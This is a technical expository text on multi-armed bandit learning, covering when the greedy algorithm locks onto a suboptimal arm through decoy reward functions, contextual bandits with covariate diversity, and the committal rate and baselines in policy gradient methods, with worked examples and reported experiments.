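A reward function assigns a mean reward to every arm. A reward structure is the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, and it includes the true one. If the arms are unrelated, the set contains every combination of means. If the learner knows that the means of two arms add up to 1.2, the set contains only reward functions that satisfy this.

In each round, Greedy finds the possible function that best fits all past rewards, the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between those rewards and the means it assigns. Greedy then plays that function's best arm.

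Suppose greedy has played some suboptimal arm so often that it knows the arm's mean exactly. It will leave the arm only if that knowledge counts against the arm. It doesn't if some possible function gives the arm the same mean and also makes it the best arm. Such a function is a decoy. In symbols, with f* for the truth, a* for the best arm and a for the decoy arm, a decoy f satisfies

f(a) = f*(a) < f*(a*), where a is the best arm under f.

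Rewards from the decoy arm fit the decoy and the truth equally well, so no amount of playing the arm can tell them apart.

Slivkins and colleagues call a suboptimal arm self-identifiable if its true mean, together with the structure, is enough to show that it is not the best arm. A problem instance consists of a structure and the true function, and it is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal arms are. An instance is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If a suboptimal arm is not self-identifiable, some possible function gives that arm its true mean and makes it the best, and that function is a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, the decoy arm's true mean is not enough to rule it out.

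A learner can rule out a trap without learning every arm's mean. In an example from Slivkins and colleagues' conference poster, three arms have means (2, 1, 3), and the other possibilities are (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5). Learning that arm 1 has mean 2 rules out only (7, 6, 5), but arm 1 isn't the best arm in either remaining case, so it cannot be a trap.

### A trap with two possible truths

Let rewards be normally distributed with variance 1. Arm A has mean 0.7 and arm B has mean 0.5, and the only alternative is that A has mean 0.3 and B has mean 0.5. This alternative is a decoy because B has the same mean under both reward functions and is the best arm under the second.

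Greedy starts with one sample of A. The function whose value for A is nearer to A's average fits better, so greedy plays A if the average is above 0.5 and B if it is below. A single sample falls below 0.5 with probability Φ(−0.2) = 0.42, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. In that case greedy plays B forever, because samples of B can't change which function fits better.

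Runs that start on A can also get stuck on B. Each play of A changes its average, and if that average ever falls below 0.5, greedy switches to B and never returns. By a standard formula for random walks, the total probability of ending up on B is about 0.75, so expected regret grows by about 0.15 per round.

With n warm-up samples of A, the probability of choosing B at the start is Φ(−0.2√n):

| Warm-up samples of A | Stuck on B from the first choice | Stuck on B sooner or later |
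|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.16 | about 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 0.04 |

More warm-up data makes the trap rarer, but regret is still linear at n = 100, with a slope of about 0.008.

If the true function were (0.3, 0.5), the same structure would contain no trap, because A would be the suboptimal arm and its mean of 0.3 would rule out the other function. Whether the greedy algorithm can get stuck therefore depends on both the true function and the structure, which is why Slivkins and colleagues classify individual instances instead of analyzing only the worst case over a structure.

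### The theorem and its proof

The bounds depend on the function-gap Γ, which is the smallest non-zero difference between the mean a given function assigns to an arm and the mean any other possible function assigns to the same arm. In the example, Γ is 0.4. K is the number of arms and T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds.

- If the instance is self-identifiable, greedy's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t), whatever the warm-up data.
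- If the instance has a decoy and the warm-up data consist of one sample per arm, then with some probability p > 0 greedy plays the decoy arm in every later round. Expected regret is at least p × (the decoy arm's gap) × (t − T₀), and p is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now the function-gap of the decoy.

The proof of failure relies on two events. The first is that the warm-up data are misleading because the sample of every arm except the decoy arm lands within Γ/2 of the mean that the decoy assigns to it. The second is that the running average of the decoy arm stays within Γ/2 of its true mean in all later rounds.

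When both happen, every arm's average is within Γ/2 of its value under the decoy. Any other value a possible function could give that arm is at least Γ away from the decoy's, so it fits worse. The decoy is then the best-fitting function, and greedy plays the decoy arm. This adds data only to the decoy arm, whose average stays close to its mean by assumption, so the same thing happens in every later round. As in the proof for unrelated arms, the two events are independent. Both have positive probability, because a normal sample can land in any interval, and an average that converges to its mean has some chance of always staying close to it.

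The resulting bound is very weak. With the unnamed constant set to 1, it gives e^(−12.5) for the example, or about four in a million, while the real probability is 0.75. Much of the gap comes from requirements that only matter when many functions are possible. For instance, the first event requires A's sample to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, which has probability 0.15, though any sample below 0.5 would be enough.

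For the positive half, suppose greedy has played some suboptimal arm more than about K log t / Γ² times. With high probability, every arm's average is close enough to its true mean that the true function's total squared error is at most of order K log t. Any function with the wrong mean for this arm differs from the arm's average by at least Γ/2, and the arm has enough samples to make that function's total squared error larger. The best-fitting function therefore has the right mean for this arm. Since the instance is self-identifiable, the arm is not the best one under that function, so greedy doesn't play it again.

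Slivkins and colleagues show that, on a self-identifiable instance, any algorithm, not just greedy, has sublinear regret if it stops playing an arm once the data show, with high confidence, the arm's mean and that the arm is suboptimal. (Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε doesn't qualify, because it keeps playing such arms.) A similar condition determines which problems an outside attacker can exploit with little manipulation.

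Greedy can fail on problems that are easy for a good algorithm and succeed on harder ones. Slivkins and colleagues make this point with the Graves–Lai coefficient, which measures how much regret the best possible algorithm must incur to confirm that it has found the truth. When the true means are (0.7, 0.5), the coefficient is zero, because playing the best arm, A, is enough to rule out a mean of 0.3 for A. When they are (0.3, 0.5), a good algorithm has to keep checking A occasionally, and each check adds regret. Greedy has linear regret on the first instance, and it does well on the second only because it skips the checks.

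### Traps that open eventually

A decoy has to match the truth exactly on the decoy arm. If the alternative in the example were (0.3, 0.49) instead of (0.3, 0.5), there would be no decoy, but greedy could still incur a lot of regret before it escaped. Suppose A's single warm-up sample is 0. The alternative fits that sample better than the truth does, by 0.4 in squared error. Each later play of B reduces this advantage by only 0.0001 on average, because the two predictions for B differ by only 0.01. Greedy therefore plays B about 4,000 times on average before it returns to A, incurring about 800 in regret. The function-gap is now 0.01, and the factor 1/Γ² in the positive half allows for this kind of delay.

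A few thousand rounds are too few to distinguish this instance from one with a real decoy. The theorem separates problems by their long-run behavior, and in practice a self-identifiable problem with a tiny function-gap can be worse than a problem whose decoy rarely traps the learner.

### When one unknown number drives every arm

Now suppose the learner knows only that the two means add up to 1.2. The true means are still 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. If greedy learns B's mean, it can subtract it from 1.2 to get A's mean, so B cannot trap it.

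Here a reward from B is as informative about A as a reward from A itself, because subtracting it from 1.2 gives a normal draw with mean 0.7 and variance 1, the same distribution as A's rewards. After n plays in total, of either arm, greedy prefers B with probability Φ(−0.1√n). Summing over all n gives about 50 expected plays of B, so total expected regret is about 10 however long the algorithm runs.

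Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study the general version, in which every arm's mean is a known linear function of a single unknown number Z. As long as Z affects every arm, the player eventually learns it whatever arms they choose. Greedy therefore settles on the best arm with probability 1, as does the optimal policy for a player who discounts the future. Rothschild and later authors found that learning can be incomplete when the arms are independent. For any fixed Z, greedy's total regret stays bounded. If Z is drawn from a distribution with bounded density, total regret averaged over Z grows no faster than log T, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of arms.

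The result fails if even one arm doesn't depend on Z, because playing that arm is like returning to the old price in the pricing example. Mersereau and colleagues call such an arm a retirement option. With normally distributed rewards, they show that both greedy and the optimal discounting player have a positive probability of retiring when another arm is better, provided that retirement looks best for some values of Z. Arm B in the two-function example is a retirement option with a known value of 0.5.

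### Linear, smooth and curved rewards

Most reward structures that researchers study connect the arms in some way. Slivkins and colleagues check several standard ones, after rounding the possible values to a grid so that the list of functions is finite, and find that almost every instance still has a decoy.

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose a web page has two design options, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The best page has both options on and a mean reward of 0.8. The page with the first on and the second off has a mean reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the weights were 0.2 and −0.2, that page would still have a mean reward of 0.4, but it would be the best of the four. Showing it repeatedly reveals only that the first weight exceeds the second by 0.4, which is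 true of both pairs of weights, so (0.2, −0.2) is a decoy.

The general proof likewise takes the best arm, flips the feature with the smallest weight, and finds new weights under which the flipped arm is best and keeps its true mean. This works with two or more features, except in a few instances where the flipped arm's mean is close to zero or below.

Lipschitz bandits assume only that the means of two arms differ by at most a known distance between the arms, so similar arms, such as nearby prices, have similar means. Any suboptimal arm with a mean above zero can then be a decoy arm. If its mean stays the same and the means of all other arms fall with distance from it as fast as the assumption permits, down to zero if necessary, the resulting function still satisfies the assumption but peaks at the wrong arm.

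Knowing the shape of the reward curve doesn't help much either. Suppose the mean reward at setting x is 0.8 − (x − 0.5)², so the best setting is 0.5, and the learner knows the curvature but not the location or height of the peak. At x = 0.4 the true mean is 0.79. A curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.4 with a height of 0.79 passes through the same point, so it is a decoy. A learner stuck at 0.4 loses only 0.01 per round, but the same construction works further from the peak, and a learner stuck at 0.2 would lose 0.09. Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials of higher degree, under mild conditions on the coefficients.

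In all these cases, a learner that played several different arms would soon have accurate estimates of the weights or the curve. Greedy may not, because it can settle on one arm before it has enough data.

### Customers who differ

In many applications, the learner sees information about each person before choosing an arm, such as a patient's age and test results or a visitor's browsing history. This information is the context, and a bandit problem that includes it is a contextual bandit. The learner looks for a good policy, which is a rule that assigns an arm to every context.

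Decoys are rarer in this setting because a decoy must match, in every context, the true mean reward of the arm that a suboptimal policy assigns. Slivkins and colleagues extend both halves of the theorem to this setting, with an extra factor that depends on the probability of the rarest context.

Some linear contextual bandits have a decoy and others do not. If each arm's features vary enough across customers to cover every direction, independently of the other arms' features, the rewards of any policy determine all the weights and there is no decoy. Very small variation is enough. Earlier work that Slivkins and colleagues cite adds random noise of size σ to the features and bounds greedy's regret at roughly √T/σ, so less variation slows learning but does not cause lock-in.

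*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) explains how differences among customers can replace deliberate exploration. In its model, each arm has its own unknown weights, and all arms use the same customer features. Suppose there is one feature, which is +1 for half of the customers and −1 for the rest. If the greedy algorithm estimates a higher weight for arm 1, it gives arm 1 to the +1 customers and arm 2 to the −1 customers. If it estimates a higher weight for arm 2, it does the opposite. Either way, each arm gets half of the customers, so both estimates keep improving and the algorithm corrects the order of the weights if it was wrong.

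Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. For a vector of features X, it requires the smallest eigenvalue of

E[X Xᵀ × 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

to be at least some λ₀ > 0 for every vector u. The indicator 1{X·u ≥ 0} selects the customers on one side of a dividing line, and with two arms, greedy's current estimates always divide the customers by such a line. The condition therefore guarantees that the customers on either side still differ from one another in every direction, wherever greedy draws the line.

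Each arm therefore gets at least a fixed share of the customers in expectation, namely λ₀ divided by the squared length of the longest possible feature vector. In the ±1 example, this share is one half. The data on each arm are also varied enough for the estimation error to shrink like 1/√t. Greedy then misassigns only customers for whom the two arms are nearly equal. Both the share of such customers and the loss on each are of order 1/√t, so the loss in round t is of order 1/t and total regret is of order log T. No algorithm can achieve a lower order.

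This guarantee covers two arms. With three or more, greedy's estimates can make one arm look second best for every customer, so that arm gets no data.

Covariate diversity also fails if the arms have intercepts, a part of each arm's reward that is the same for all customers. Suppose a few bad results make greedy estimate arm 2's intercept far too low. Arm 2 then looks worse for both the +1 and the −1 customers, so greedy stops playing it despite the variety among customers. This is a serious restriction because nearly every regression model used in practice has an intercept. Slivkins and colleagues use the same weakness to construct a decoy. In their construction, one arm has a feature that never varies and that no other arm shares, and the decoy gives this feature a weight of −1 when its true weight is +1.

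Diversity among customers helps only if the learner can generalize from one customer to another. In the contextual version of the Lipschitz problem, a reward gives information about similar customers and arms but very little about distant ones, so almost every instance again has a decoy.

### Checking whether greedy is learning

A learner often can't know in advance whether its customers are varied enough. The Greedy-First algorithm of Bastani and colleagues plays greedily and monitors the variety of the data on each arm. If the smallest eigenvalue of an arm's data matrix falls below λ₀t/4, it switches to an algorithm that explores deliberately. Greedy-First's regret is of order log T whether or not covariate diversity holds.

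They tested Greedy-First on 1,000 simulated problems with two arms, three features and 10,000 rounds. When the features satisfied covariate diversity, greedy had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First never switched to exploration. After they added an intercept, greedy's average regret was linear and Greedy-First did best. Greedy-First switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or in 139 under a different way of drawing the true weights, so it avoided exploring in the many runs where greedy was learning anyway.

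Results on four medical datasets were more mixed. Greedy matched the best algorithms on two of them but got stuck on a third, which contained fetal heart recordings. On the fourth, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, greedy had the lowest regret of all the algorithms even though it never gave any patient the high dose. Only a few patients need that dose, so over a few thousand patients, learning when to prescribe it adds more regret than it removes. Bastani and colleagues expect the exploring algorithms to overtake greedy on a longer horizon. Despite its low regret, greedy shows a kind of lock-in here that harms only the patients who need the high dose, since they never get it. The reward was 1 for the right dose and 0 for any other, so the test treated all dosing errors as equally serious.

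### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner makes a sequence of decisions and sees where each one leads. Slivkins and colleagues cover this with a general framework in which the learner picks a policy for a whole episode, then receives a reward and any other observations, such as the states it passed through. An unknown true model gives the probability of every outcome under every policy. The greedy algorithm follows the best policy of whichever model makes the past data most likely.

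In this setting, a decoy is a model that matches the truth in everything the learner sees while following the decoy policy, including the additional observations. Extra feedback can therefore remove traps. For example, a driver might take the same road every day because it seems faster than the other one. If the driver sees only that road, this belief can last forever, even if it is false. If the car's navigation system also reports the other road's travel time after each trip, a model that is wrong about that road no longer matches what the driver sees.

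The proof of failure again needs misleading warm-up data followed by stable results, but it obtains the misleading data differently. If the decoy model generated the warm-up data, then with enough samples of each policy, the decoy would be the most likely model with probability at least 0.9. The data actually come from the true model, but by assumption no outcome is more than B times as likely under one possible model as under another. The true model can therefore also produce data that make the decoy the most likely model, with a probability that is smaller by a factor of at most B for each warm-up sample.

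Those factors multiply quickly. With B = 2, ten policies, a hundred models, a model-gap (the counterpart of the function-gap) of 0.1 and the unnamed constants set to 1, the theorem requires about 220 warm-up samples of each policy. The guaranteed probability of getting stuck is then 0.9/2^2,200, which is less than one in 10^600. Regret is still linear mathematically, but no one would observe a failure that rare, so for a real system the result shows little beyond whether a trap exists.

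### What the classification leaves open

The exact dividing line holds for finite lists of functions. In a continuous structure, other functions come arbitrarily close to the truth, so the function-gap is zero and the bounds give no information. Rounding to a grid avoids this, but the grid must be the same for all functions. If the learner rounds one function to multiples of 0.1 and another to multiples of 0.2, two functions that agreed on an arm may no longer agree, and the rounding alone may remove a decoy.

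For continuous structures with finitely many arms, Slivkins and colleagues prove a weaker version with a margin ε. Greedy succeeds if every suboptimal arm can be recognized as suboptimal from its mean, even when that mean is known only to within ε. In the example where the means add up to 1.2, any ε below 0.1 works, because B is worse than A whenever its mean is less than 0.6. Greedy can fail if there is a decoy such that every function within distance ε of it is also possible. The best-fitting function may then keep changing forever, but the changes are too small to alter which arm has the highest mean under it.

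Taken literally, the requirement on the decoy rules out any structure in which one arm's mean is known exactly, because changing that mean slightly gives an impossible function. It also rules out linear structures with more arms than weights, for the same reason. Slivkins and colleagues nevertheless write that it typically excludes only a small fraction of a continuous class, such as the linear functions. Greedy still gets stuck in some of the excluded problems, as Mersereau and colleagues showed for the retirement option, so a continuous problem without such a decoy isn't necessarily safe.

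The definitions of success and failure are also asymmetric. Greedy succeeds if regret is sublinear for all warm-up data, and fails if regret is linear for some of it. An instance with a decoy therefore counts as a failure even if a hundred warm-up samples would reduce the risk to a few percent. Neither half of the theorem applies unless the true function is among those the learner considers possible.

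### How greedy does in experiments

In the largest practical comparison, greedy did better than the theory might lead one to expect. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) turned more than 500 labelled datasets into contextual bandits, in which the algorithm sees an example, picks a label and learns only whether that label was right. Since the data contain the correct answers, the experimenters can measure exactly how much each algorithm loses.

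RegCB performed best overall, with Greedy a close second. RegCB builds confidence bounds around its predictions and plays the most promising arm, much as UCB does. On 330 datasets not used for tuning, Bietti and colleagues counted how often each method beat another by a statistically significant margin. Greedy had 54 more wins than losses against epsilon-greedy, 50 more against an approximate form of Thompson sampling, and 7 fewer against RegCB.

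Greedy's position depended on how losses were coded. These results come from coding a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0. With 0 for right and 1 for wrong, greedy fell to 64 net losses against RegCB. The problem is the same under both codings, but the algorithm's starting estimates mean different things, and an algorithm that never explores is sensitive to those estimates. Greedy also fell behind when the experimenters tuned every method separately for each dataset, perhaps because it has fewer settings to tune.

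Greedy's success doesn't seem to come only from short horizons. About 70% of the multiclass datasets have no more than a thousand examples, but greedy did just as well on the larger ones. On the 43 held-out datasets with at least 10,000 examples, it had only 3 more losses than wins against RegCB, and 34 more wins than losses against epsilon-greedy. Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy explores because the contexts vary, as in the theory of Bastani and colleagues, perhaps with help from noise in the learning procedure and random tie-breaking. They didn't test this explanation directly. On some datasets, greedy failed badly and a method that explores on purpose did much better.

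Greedy can also do well when there is a trap and no context. Zhou and colleagues' version of greedy, with well-chosen imaginary results, matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms on unrelated arms over the horizons they tried. Their analysis requires the imaginary results to average at least the best arm's true mean, so every arm's estimate starts at or above its true mean, and greedy needs many low results before it stops choosing an arm. Slivkins and colleagues mention another favourable case from earlier work, in which so many arms are nearly optimal that greedy is likely to settle on one of them.

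These results support using greedy when customers vary a lot or the horizon is short, but they don't help an operator find out afterwards whether greedy got stuck. Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's records to estimate how well a policy of choosing labels at random would have done, a quantity whose true value was known. The estimates from epsilon-greedy's records were good, especially on large datasets, but those from greedy's were poor because its records contain almost nothing about the labels it had stopped choosing.

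## How quickly can an algorithm commit to an arm before lock-in becomes possible?

Epsilon-greedy kept useful records in those experiments because, unlike greedy, it never stopped choosing any label. Many learning algorithms fall between the two. They give every arm some probability of being chosen, but that probability shrinks as they come to favour another arm. Such an algorithm could return to the best arm in any round, but whether it ever does depends on how fast the probability shrinks.

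### When a run on one arm can last forever

Suppose an algorithm starts a run on arm B. Let q(t) be the probability that it plays some other arm in round t, given that the run has lasted until then. The run survives round t with probability 1 − q(t), so the probability that it never ends is

(1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × (1 − q(3)) × …

If every q(t) is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum of all the q(t) is finite. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the product over the first n rounds is at most e^(−sum of the first n q(t)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some round the remaining q(t) add up to less than 1/2. The chance that any of those later rounds ends the run is then below 1/2, so the run continues through all of them with probability above 1/2. The earlier rounds contribute finitely many positive factors, so the whole product is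 positive.

Suppose a run that has reached round t ends there with probability q(t), starting at t = 2. If q(t) = 1/t, the probability of surviving through round n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n, which falls to zero, so the run is certain to end. Its average length is still infinite, because the probabilities 1/n add up to infinity. If q(t) = 1/t², the survival probability is (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches one half, so the run has a one-half probability of never ending. After a thousand rounds, the first run has survived with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.5005.

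After a run ends, the algorithm may start another, so lock-in depends on the whole history. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, an algorithm plays an arm infinitely often exactly when the probabilities it gives that arm sum to infinity over all rounds. The exploration rate K/(d²t) from the first section has a sum that grows like log T, so epsilon-greedy with this rate never abandons an arm but explores in only order log T rounds. With a rate proportional to 1/t², it would explore only finitely often.

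### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this criterion into a measure of how aggressive an algorithm is. Imagine forcing the algorithm to play one arm in every round, whatever its own probabilities are, while it updates on the rewards as usual. Its probability π(t) of playing that arm will typically climb towards 1. The committal rate on the arm is the largest power α for which the remainder 1 − π(t) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, up to a constant factor:

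κ = sup { α ≥ 0 : t^α × (1 − π(t)) stays bounded as t grows }.

A remainder of 1/t² gives a rate of 2, and a remainder of e^(−t) gives an infinite rate. If the remainder never approaches zero, as in epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε, the rate is 0.

Their main theorem concerns algorithms that should converge to the best arm with probability 1, meaning that the probability of playing it goes to 1 in almost every run. Such convergence requires a committal rate of at most 1 on every suboptimal arm that starts with positive probability. This follows from the criterion above. If the rate on B exceeds 1, the remainder is at most a constant times 1/t^α for some α above 1. Those terms have a finite sum, so an endless run on B has positive probability.

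The condition is not sufficient. An algorithm that never updates its probabilities has a committal rate of 0 on every arm and never converges to any of them. Mei and colleagues also describe a "wandering" algorithm that never settles because it lowers an arm's probability each time it plays the arm. An endless run is possible even at a rate of exactly 1. A remainder of 1/(t log² t) has a committal rate of 1, because the logarithmic factor does not change the exponent of t, but its sum over t is finite. Starting from t = 3, a run with this remainder lasts forever with probability about 0.32.

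These results assume noiseless rewards, so each arm gives the same reward every time. Mei and colleagues call this a significant limitation. The only randomness is in the algorithm's own choices. This makes the failures more striking, because trying each arm once would reveal the best one.

### Two learners on the same arms

Policy gradient methods are a family of learning algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that should raise the expected reward. In the bandit version, the algorithm keeps a score for each arm and plays each arm with probability proportional to e^score, a rule known as softmax. Two members of the family differ only in how they update the scores after arm a pays reward r:

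- Softmax policy gradient raises a's score by η(1 − π_a)r and lowers every other arm b's score by ηπ_b r.
- Natural policy gradient raises a's score by ηr/π_a and leaves the other scores alone.

Here π_a is the probability of playing arm a before the update, and η is the learning rate, or step size. Dividing by π_a compensates for the algorithm rarely seeing the reward of an arm it rarely plays.

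Let arm A always give a reward of 0.7 and arm B a reward of 0.5, with η = 1 and equal starting scores. The table shows the probability that the algorithm has played only B.

| Rounds so far | Softmax policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.244 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.242 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.242 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.242 |

Under natural policy gradient, each play of B adds at least 0.5 to B's lead over A, so the probability of A shrinks by a factor of at least e^0.5, or 1.65, each time. The sum of those probabilities is finite, and the committal rate is infinite. The runs that never leave B contribute at least 0.242 × 0.2 × T, or about 0.048T, to the regret.

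Softmax policy gradient makes smaller updates as it commits to an arm. If z is B's lead over A and q is the probability of playing A, one play of B raises z by 2ηrq. Once z is large, q is close to e^(−z), so e^z grows by about 2ηr per play, and after t plays q is about 1/(2ηrt). In the example, this is 1/t, whose sum over t is infinite. A larger reward or learning rate changes the constant but not the power of t, so the committal rate is 1 for any positive reward.

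### Fast convergence or certain convergence

If an algorithm knew every arm's reward and could compute the gradient exactly, natural policy gradient would be much better than softmax policy gradient, because its shortfall from the best reward would shrink exponentially rather than as 1/t. When the algorithm learns only from the arm it plays, softmax policy gradient is the better choice, and Mei and colleagues prove that this reversal holds for more than one method.

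Their theorem applies to algorithms that have the same committal rate on the best arm and on at least one suboptimal arm. It also assumes that always playing the best arm leaves its probability at least as high as any other history would. Such an algorithm can converge to the best arm with probability 1, or it can have a positive chance of converging to some single arm faster than 1/t, but not both. Converging to the best arm faster than 1/t requires a committal rate above 1 on that arm. Some suboptimal arm then has the same rate, so the algorithm could play that arm forever.

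A shortfall of order 1/t adds up to regret of order log T, while one that shrinks like a higher power of 1/t adds up to constant regret. So an algorithm of this kind can have runs in which it almost stops losing reward, as greedy does when it settles on A, only if it has other runs with linear regret. A learner with outside information can avoid this trade-off. Mei and colleagues give the example of a learner that knows a threshold between the best and second-best rewards, raises an arm's probability when its reward is above the threshold, and lowers it otherwise.

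The theorem also gives an explanation for why the same reinforcement learning program can do well or badly depending on the random seed. Researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO, two widely used methods, as versions of natural policy gradient. If that is right, some seeds will fail however carefully the programmer tunes the method.

One remedy for lock-in is to run several copies of the algorithm and keep the best. Mei and colleagues prove that a number of independent copies proportional to log(1/δ) is enough to find the best arm with probability 1 − δ, and the successful copy still converges exponentially fast. If each copy fails independently with probability 0.3, the probability that ten copies all fail is about six in a million. The copies that lock in keep losing reward until somebody compares them, so the remedy limits regret only if the comparison comes early. With noisy rewards, the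 comparison also takes data. The calculation assumes independent failures, but someone who falsifies the same arm's results in every copy would make them fail together.

### What the baseline does

Practical policy gradient methods usually subtract a number b, the baseline, from each reward before they update. This leaves the average update unchanged and is usually meant to reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that the baseline also determines whether natural policy gradient can lock in.

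A play makes an arm more likely to be chosen again if r − b is positive and less likely if it is negative. If b is below every reward, each play therefore raises the probability of the arm just played, however bad the arm is. With two arms that always pay 1 and 0, and b between 0 and 1, playing the good arm raises its score and playing the bad arm lowers its score, so every round moves the algorithm towards the good arm. Chung and colleagues prove that with a fixed negative b, an endless run on the bad arm has positive probability. If the good arm starts with probability 27% and b = −1, then by their formula the chance of such a run is at least 55% for a step size of 1 and at least 1.1% for a step size of 0.1. In their simulations with b = −1, the algorithm ended up on the bad arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs for three increasing step sizes.

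To separate this effect from noise, they then compared the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates with baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it. Moving the baseline the same distance in either direction increases the variance equally. They ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline on three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with 88% of the probability on the worst arm. With both the lower baseline and the minimum-variance one, some runs settled on the 0.7 arm. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline can be lower than the second-best arm's reward, and then each play of that arm raises its probability.

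*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up, extends the fix to noisy rewards. It proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, if the baseline is the expected reward under the current probabilities and the step size shrinks in a prescribed way. The updates have unbounded variance with or without this baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain the convergence. However, both the baseline and the step size in the theorem depend on the arms' true means, which a real learner would have to estimate.

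### An older rule with noisy rewards

Mathematical psychologists and engineers had studied a similar learner decades earlier, under the name linear reward-inaction. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, describe it as a way to divide a fund between two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the trader did outstandingly well, they receive a fraction γ of the other's share. Otherwise the shares stay the same. The better trader succeeds with probability p_A and the worse with probability p_B, so the feedback is noisy.

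During a run of checks on B, each success by B multiplies A's share by 1 − γ, so each check multiplies it by 1 − p_B γ on average. A's share is also the chance that the next check is on A, which would end the run. If γ is constant, these chances shrink exponentially and have a finite sum, so the run may never end and the whole fund can go to the worse trader. Lamberton and colleagues call such an algorithm fallible. They prove that, if A starts with share x, the probability of this outcome is at least (1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ)). With equal starting shares and p_B = 0.5, this lower bound is 1/16 for γ = 0.5 and about one in a million for γ = 0.1.

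With a step that shrinks as γ = C/(n + C) on day n, A's average share during a run on B falls like n^(−C p_B). The sum of these shares over all days is finite only if C p_B is above 1. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is infallible, meaning that it converges to the better trader with probability 1, if and only if C ≤ 1/p_B. Setting C = 1 is therefore always safe. A larger C reallocates faster but is safe only if the worse trader's success probability is at most 1/C.

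### Noisy rewards and large steps

Proofs for softmax policy gradient with noisy rewards came later and in stages. *Regret Analysis of a Markov Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-arm Bandits* (2020) proved logarithmic regret for a related rule that updates the probabilities directly, if the learning rate is small enough relative to the gaps. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) then showed that under softmax policy gradient with a small constant step size, an arm's probability never decays faster than 1/t. The algorithm therefore plays every arm infinitely often and converges to the best one.

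*Small steps no more* (2025) removed the limit on the step size, for arms with bounded rewards and no two equal means. Suppose the algorithm played only one arm infinitely often. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the probabilities of the other arms would then have finite sums. An arm's score changes in proportion to its probability in rounds when it isn't played, so the other arms' scores would stay bounded. The favoured arm's updates are proportional to the total probability of the others, so its score would stay bounded too. But with all scores bounded, every arm's probability would stay above some positive level, and the algorithm would play every arm infinitely often, a contradiction. So at least two arms get infinitely many plays. With two arms, the better arm's score rises on average in every round, and this drift eventually outweighs the noise. A longer argument covers more arms. *Rethinking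 the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to scores that are linear functions of the arms' features, under conditions on those features.

Convergence with probability 1 rules out permanent lock-in but says little about any particular horizon. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found that for two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, the learning rate has a threshold close to the gap Δ. Below it, regret is of order log T. Above it, some problems have regret of about T^(1 − Δ/η), which for a gap of 0.1 and η = 0.5 is T^0.8. They ran 10,000 simulations for each learning rate with a gap of 0.1, and counted the runs that did worse than choosing arms at random:

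| Learning rate | 5,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

In the last row, only about one in eight failed runs recovers when the horizon doubles. This agrees with the theory, in which the share of failures shrinks like T^(−0.2), or by 13% per doubling. Many of these runs stay locked in over any horizon a user would care about.

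The proof of the polynomial regret uses a second arm that always pays 0. Playing it changes no scores, so the committal rate on it is 0. The failure comes from the best arm, whose rewards are +1 or −1. A bad streak in its first plays can push the probability of playing it below 1/(2T), and then with probability at least one half the algorithm doesn't play it again before round T. Greedy gets stuck in the same way when the best arm does poorly early on.

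More arms make the problem worse. Baudry and colleagues prove that the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/K for K arms, and conjecture a threshold of about 2Δ/K. In a continuous-time approximation, Lattimore (2026), *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, finds a harder case with one best arm, one slightly worse arm and many very bad ones. As the scores of the bad arms fall, those of the top two rise, and whichever gets ahead by chance rises faster. By the time the bad arms no longer matter, one of the top two has nearly all the probability. Regret is then at least a constant times ΔT unless the learning rate is of order Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arms.

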